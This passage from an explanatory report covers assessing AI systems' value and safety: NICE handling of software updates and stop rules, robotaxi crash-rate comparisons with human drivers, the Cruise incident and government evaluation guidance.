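The supplier should compare every update with the version the committee assessed, because small losses between successive versions can add up. Suppose the prostate software has a sensitivity of 90%, and the plan allows each monthly update to be up to half a percentage point worse than the previous version. Twelve updates could all pass while sensitivity fell to 84%.

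A plan that satisfies a regulator may leave out what matters to an HTA body. An update that makes software slightly more likely to flag healthy people might be safe enough for the regulator but make the software cost more than it saves, as extra recalls did for CAD in Britain. A plan for HTA therefore needs limits on false alarms, staff time and price as well as on missed disease.

### Stop criteria

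Hill and colleagues also want NICE to set out in advance when hospitals should restrict or stop using a system. Their examples include a regulator withdrawing approval, a formal safety warning, missing monitoring data and use outside the agreed conditions. Contracts should allow a hospital to suspend the system in such cases.

A numerical stop rule needs enough cases to be reliable. If software with 90% sensitivity reads scans from 100 people with cancer in a year, it will miss ten cancers on average, but it could easily miss 14 by chance. A hospital that stopped using the software after 14 misses would often be reacting to bad luck, so hospitals should pool their results.

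Stopping use of the system also requires staff who can still do the work without it. The Norwegian trial is reassuring about experienced endoscopists, but some of the less experienced ones did very few colonoscopies after the software was removed. A hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI to keep staff in practice. The Polish result suggests that detection rates might be lower in these sessions, so the hospital should monitor them.

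### How much NICE could do soon

Hill and colleagues rank their recommendations by how easily NICE could adopt them. The ranking is their own judgment.

| Remedy | Feasibility | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Include the cost of monitoring and updates in economic models | High, near term | Few, because NICE already considers continuing costs |
| Tie guidance to a version, settings and use, with review triggers | Moderate, after a pilot | No agreed way to describe settings or identify important changes |
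| Allow conditional use with stop criteria | Moderate | Frequent reassessment and unclear responsibilities |
| Require a standard description of the system | Low, longer term | Suppliers do not provide the information consistently |
| Require change control plans | Low, longer term | NICE would have to follow updates between reviews |

NICE cannot tie guidance to a system's settings without a description of them, and a change plan is the most practical way to keep guidance current through routine updates. NICE could start with a one-page description that names the model, the data it can read, the actions it can take and who approves them, which would be enough to apply most of the triggers.

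NICE's record is a reason for caution about relying on scheduled reviews. Its technology appraisals often gave a review date, but Hill and colleagues report that NICE relatively rarely carried out these reviews, partly because of competing work. New evidence can also be hard to spot. If it is in a patient registry that nobody regularly analyses, NICE has to pay for much of the analysis before it knows whether a review is worthwhile.

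Frequent updates would add a lot of work. If each of the 236 digital technologies that NICE staff counted had one update a month, suppliers would send NICE 2,832 notices a year. Even if only one in 100 triggered a review, NICE would have to do about 28 reviews a year, compared with 33 digital evaluations in total since 2010. A review can be much shorter than a full evaluation, but NICE would still need more staff or a very strict filter.

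In *A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment*, Kanakapura Sriranga, Vasey and colleagues (2026) propose assessing a product throughout its life in five stages: tests before clinical use, "shadow mode", early use with patients, a comparative study, and surveillance. In shadow mode the system runs without affecting care, so this stage would also be a safe way to test updates. The framework is still in pilot studies and does not settle who pays, although they attribute the lack of evidence mainly to a lack of funding and incentives for manufacturers.

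### The incentive to hide an update

Hill and colleagues warn that if the rules for reassessment are too strict, suppliers may make changes quietly to avoid it. If the rules are too loose, important changes will go through without scrutiny.

Suppose declaring a change triggers a review that costs the supplier £200,000 in studies and delayed sales, and hospitals would claim £1 million if they discovered an undeclared change. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the change costs £100,000 on average, half as much as declaring it. Declaring is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 20%.

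NICE could make it easier to report updates honestly by requiring only a short notice for those that stay within an agreed plan. Hospitals could make it more likely that they detect unreported changes by running the same stored cases through the system every week. A copilot's drafts vary even when nothing has changed, so the hospital first has to measure the normal range. If about ten of 200 test drafts usually leave out a drug allergy and one week 25 do, something has almost certainly changed, even if the version number is the same.

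## Applying the method outside medicine

A city considering robotaxis (self-driving taxis) or a benefits office considering fraud software faces much the same questions as a hospital: what would happen without the AI system, which decisions the system would change, how those changes would affect people, and what the system would cost. The table lists the steps in order for three systems.

| Step | Robotaxis | Software that picks benefit claims for fraud checks | A chatbot on a government website |
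|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The trips people would otherwise make by taxi, car or bus | Caseworkers who pick claims using current rules | The existing web pages and phone line |
| Changed decisions | When to brake, turn and give way | Claims that staff check, or stop checking, because of the software | What people apply for, and whether they call |
| Outcomes | Deaths, injuries, damage, travel time | Money recovered, payments wrongly stopped | People who receive what they are entitled to |
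| Costs | Cars, remote staff, extra traffic | Licence, caseworkers' time, appeals | Licence, monitoring, putting wrong answers right |
| Best practical evidence | Crash rates on the same roads | A trial that picks some claims each way | A trial that offers the chatbot to some visitors |
| Reason to review | A new city or faster roads | Power to stop a payment without a person | A new language model |

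Robotaxi decisions affect outcomes fairly directly, because a crash is already close to the harm that matters. There are more steps with the fraud software, which only flags a claim. A caseworker then has to open the claim, decide whether to stop the payment and deal with any appeal. The office also never learns about fraud in claims that nobody checks, the same gap that affected the bail trial in Wisconsin. Checking a random sample of unflagged claims would help to fill it.

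Sometimes the comparator is another algorithm. Lehner and Yeo discuss replacing COMPAS, a program that American courts and parole boards use to predict whether people will reoffend. If a parolee committed a serious crime after the replacement, anyone could work out what COMPAS would have recommended. Nobody would notice the crimes that the new program prevented, so a more accurate program could get only bad publicity. Lehner and Yeo suggest giving judges both recommendations, so that the errors of each program come to light. This would also help an assessor, because the choice of program matters only when the two disagree.

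### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Its competitors publish little or no such data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million of the company's driverless miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and calculates human crash rates from state records of mileage and police-reported crashes. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). This later paper covers every company but compares only the mix of crash types.

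*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and has been submitted to a journal. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo, all crashes | Human drivers, all crashes | Waymo, injury crashes | Human drivers, injury crashes |
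|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Total | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The Austin figure is based on two crashes.

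### Building the human benchmark

Teoh and colleagues matched the places and years, and excluded freeways because driverless Waymo cars did not use them at the time. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways.

The researchers also had to count the same kinds of crash for robotaxis and human drivers. Until 2025, federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers in California and Texas generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes at least $1,000 of damage. So each of the three researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring damage to the cars' expensive sensors. At least two had to agree. They counted 64 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars, including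 39 doubtful ones that they kept to be cautious.

Comparing all 372 of Waymo's incidents with the human drivers' police-reported crashes would have given Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

People also fail to report some crashes that they should. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of the unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead tried to leave out the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported. The two approaches depend on different assumptions, so it is reassuring that their results agree.

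Under-reporting may also explain why Waymo's advantage was only 35% in San Francisco. More than half of the human crashes in police records there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that fewer minor crashes are reported in San Francisco. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's advantage was 76% in San Francisco, close to its 81% in Phoenix.

Two differences remain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, although the speed limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage by speed limit, so the effect on the comparison is unclear. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. If crashes involving empty cars had caused injuries as often as those involving occupied cars, Waymo's injury rate would still have been roughly 70%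 lower than the human rate.

The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is equivalent to usual care and is the right comparator if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls this standard too low in its headline. A careful driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo's rate. A city could also compare robotaxis with better buses or lower speed limits, which might prevent more injuries for the same effort.

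### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), also had favourable averages. In September 2023 it compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* gives Cruise's estimates as 65% fewer collisions, 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 94% fewer in which its car was mainly to blame.

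These figures were weaker than they looked. If they cover Cruise's first million driverless miles, as seems likely, they imply about 23 collisions, only three of which carried a meaningful risk of injury. With only three, the true reduction in risky collisions could have been anywhere from about 25% to 95%. The 94% figure also depends on the assumption, set out in Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, that the human driver was mainly responsible for half of the crashes. Safe Autonomy (2023), a blog on self-driving safety, objected that the human drivers were mostly young men in leased cars, almost a third under 30.

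On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, and it then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. GM took the taxis off the road everywhere and stopped investing in them about a year later.

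Lehner and Yeo present this as a case where one freak accident outweighed a considerable benefit. In their counterfactual outcomes matrix, the accident was a bad result that the AI caused and a human driver would have avoided. That is plausible for the dragging, but a human driver might also have hit the woman.

*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds for suspension, along with a finding that the vehicles were not safe for the public. The department's order (California DMV, 2023) says that Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The department learned of the later movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

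Cruise also misled the federal regulator. Its written report left out the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Staff gave the regulator the full video the same day but never corrected the report. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Concealment matters for assessment as well as prosecution, because comparisons of crash rates depend on what companies report. Cruise sent its false report to the same regulator whose crash data Teoh and colleagues used. If companies leave out the worst details, the averages are unreliable. Lehner and Yeo suggest that robotaxi companies could reduce the damage from such accidents by publicising crashes that their cars avoided, but that would not have restored the regulator's trust in Cruise.

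Nobody can know whether California would have suspended Cruise if the company had been honest. The car's behaviour was a separate ground in the order, and Uber's self-driving programme also shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. But the California DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it did not reject the technology outright. Its decision resembled a NICE verdict that a product needs more research.

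### Government rules on comparison

The British government already asks departments to compare AI with what they did before. HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), part of the government's evaluation manual *The Magenta Book*, tells evaluators to consider an experiment first and to describe the comparison group clearly. If the comparison is with "business-as-usual", the department should document exactly what that is before it introduces the AI.

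HM Treasury says a department can randomise who gets the system, when they get it, or who receives encouragement or training to use it. Encouragement is useful when staff already have chatbots, because nobody has to give one up. Suppose a department trains a random half of its staff, and 70% of them use the tool compared with 40% of the rest. If the trained half finishes letters three minutes faster on average, and training helps only by getting more people to use the tool, then the tool saves the people who use it because of the training about ten minutes per letter (3 ÷ 0.3).

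The guidance works through four hypothetical cases: checking grant applications, summarising documents, answering questions on a government website, and deciding which patients with a chronic disease need support first. HM Treasury acknowledged that evaluators had carried out few such studies. The guidance explains how to measure effects, so a department still has to judge separately whether they are worth the cost.

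The American rules concentrate on managing risk. In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as superseding the previous administration's policy. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision.

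The minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* adds that people affected by a decision must have a remedy or a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency could use them to collect the evidence that HTA needs by recording what happens in offices with and without the AI.

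### No QALY and no threshold

A health committee can express many benefits in QALYs, but a benefits office has no accepted unit for comparing recovered money with a family's unpaid rent. Transport departments come closer to having one, because they put a monetary value on preventing a death. Elsewhere the best available method is usually a cost–consequence table, which lists each effect in its own unit and leaves decision-makers to weigh them. The figures in this table are invented.

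| Each year | Current rules | With fraud software |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overpayments found | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Money recovered | £3.0 million | £4.6 million |
| Cost of the software | – | £0.6 million |
| Correct claims checked | 8,500 | 7,700 |
| Payments wrongly stopped | 200 | 320 |
| Disabled people among the correct claims checked | 1,700 | 2,695 |

The software brings in £1 million a year after its cost, but staff wrongly stop 120 more payments, perhaps because they trust its flags too readily. The office would gain about £8,300 for each additional person whose payment it wrongly stops. The trade-off is now explicit, but managers still have to decide whether it is acceptable. Staff check fewer correct claims overall, but they check nearly 1,000 more disabled people whose claims are correct. A single total would hide that increase, which is in the last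 row of the table.

In May 2026 the British government expanded the value-for-money section of the Magenta Book, its guidance on evaluation, to cover social costs and benefits that evaluators cannot express in money, according to the Civil Service Blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

Outside health care there is also often no threshold for what else the money could do, so the office must compare the software with a specific alternative. For £600,000 it might hire 12 more caseworkers, who could each check 400 claims. At the current success rate they would recover £1.44 million, slightly less than the extra £1.6 million from the software, and wrongly stop about 96 payments, compared with 120 for the software. The choice is much closer than the comparison with current rules suggests.

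A robotaxi company spends its investors' money, so the city doesn't have to give up other services to pay for the robotaxis. The city can focus on how they affect residents, including any costs the company leaves to the public.

### Harm to people outside the assessed population

In a hospital assessment, the population is mostly the patients who receive the technology. Robotaxis affect passengers, who choose the service, but also people who don't, such as the woman who ended up under a Cruise car. An assessor should therefore list everyone the system could affect before choosing outcomes, and report the results for each group separately.

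In the IIHS study, three Waymo crashes involved cyclists. That is 1.19 times the human rate, but the confidence interval, from 0.38 to 3.69, is too wide to tell whether cyclists are safer around Waymo's cars. Waymo later reported 85% fewer crashes that injure cyclists and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians than the human benchmark. These figures matter because they cover the people who most need protection, but an independent group should check them.

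More traffic could also harm people who never use a robotaxi. At the rates in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 5.3 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before they caused as many injury crashes. Extra driving on that scale is unlikely, but a much smaller increase could cause congestion and delay buses.

Harm can also fall unevenly within a group that benefits on average. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* tells British police forces to check whether an AI tool reduces, repeats or amplifies racial disparities in policing. It warns that chatbots can be harder to use for disabled or older people.

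### Rare, severe harms

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study. On the same kinds of road, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so about one would be expected in Waymo's 50 million. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Its cars have driven much further since 2024, so researchers may soon be able to make this comparison. They would need to collect new data for another company or after a major change to the software.

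Averages also hide faults that cars share. If one human driver pulls over with someone under the car, other drivers are no more likely to do it, but every Cruise car with the same software might have done it in the same situation. The California DMV gave a similar reason for suspending the whole fleet. A single severe event can therefore be strong evidence of a specific fault, even if it barely changes the average.

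The best answer is a safety limit that the system must meet before anyone weighs costs against benefits. The limit should apply to behaviour, which can be checked in advance, because a limit on deaths per mile would take too long to test. For example, a city could require a company to show on a test track that its cars stay still after a collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the state to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before allowing them to expand.

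Such limits cover only the dangers that people think of in advance. Few would have listed a car dragging a pedestrian whom another car had thrown under it. Limits therefore have to be combined with monitoring, honest reporting and the power to stop the service. A very strict limit can also cause deaths by keeping a safer system off the road. An assessor should estimate how many, but the estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that the system is safer.

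### Systems without a single use

A general-purpose language model has no single comparator, because a department might use the same model to summarise consultation responses, draft letters and answer questions about tax. Mistakes would have different consequences in each use, so the department could not decide which uses to allow from an overall verdict on the model.

Assessors can handle this by judging one use at a time. OMB already applies its rules to each use rather than to the model, and requires most agencies to list their uses at least once a year. Hill and colleagues want suppliers to state what purpose a system has been evaluated for and how people might misuse it, because people are more likely to try untested uses of a product that seems broadly capable.

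A department with 200 uses could not run 200 full assessments. OMB encourages agencies to streamline approval for closely related uses with similar risks. A department could group its uses this way, run a trial of one from each group, and carry out a full assessment only where a mistake could cause someone to lose their income, liberty or safety.

Assessing each use separately still misses problems the uses share, such as dependence on one supplier or an update that introduces the same error everywhere. A department should examine those risks across all its uses. HTA is also a poor guide to whether a developer should release a powerful model at all. The people who might misuse the model are outside any service an assessor could study, and assessors may soon have no comparable period without the model to measure against.

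### Objections that outcomes cannot answer

Some people object to AI in parole hearings or benefit decisions even if it makes fewer mistakes than officials do. They may believe that a person should be judged by someone who can hear their explanation and be held responsible for the decision. Others object that a company is testing self-driving cars on their street without asking them. A trial that showed fewer errors or crashes would not resolve either objection.

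Current practice also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, such as pedestrians endangered by drunk drivers, so a lack of consent should not automatically rule out an AI system. But people can vote for those who set the drink-driving laws, and they may have no such influence over a company's software. The strength of the objection about consent therefore depends partly on who authorised the system and whether the public can reverse the decision.

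HM Treasury asks evaluators to consider how public attitudes could change an AI system's effects. This helps predict whether people will use a chatbot, but a low complaint rate does not make a use acceptable. A legislature, court or elected council should decide whether it is, ideally before an assessor starts measuring benefits. The assessor can inform that decision by describing how current practice affects people, including through its errors.

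Safeguards for individuals can also help. OMB's conditions for exempt pilots include letting people opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. This works for a website chatbot, because people can call instead, but pedestrians cannot opt out of AI used in traffic. For decisions about benefits or parole, a right to appeal to a person is more practical, provided the agency tells people that it used AI.
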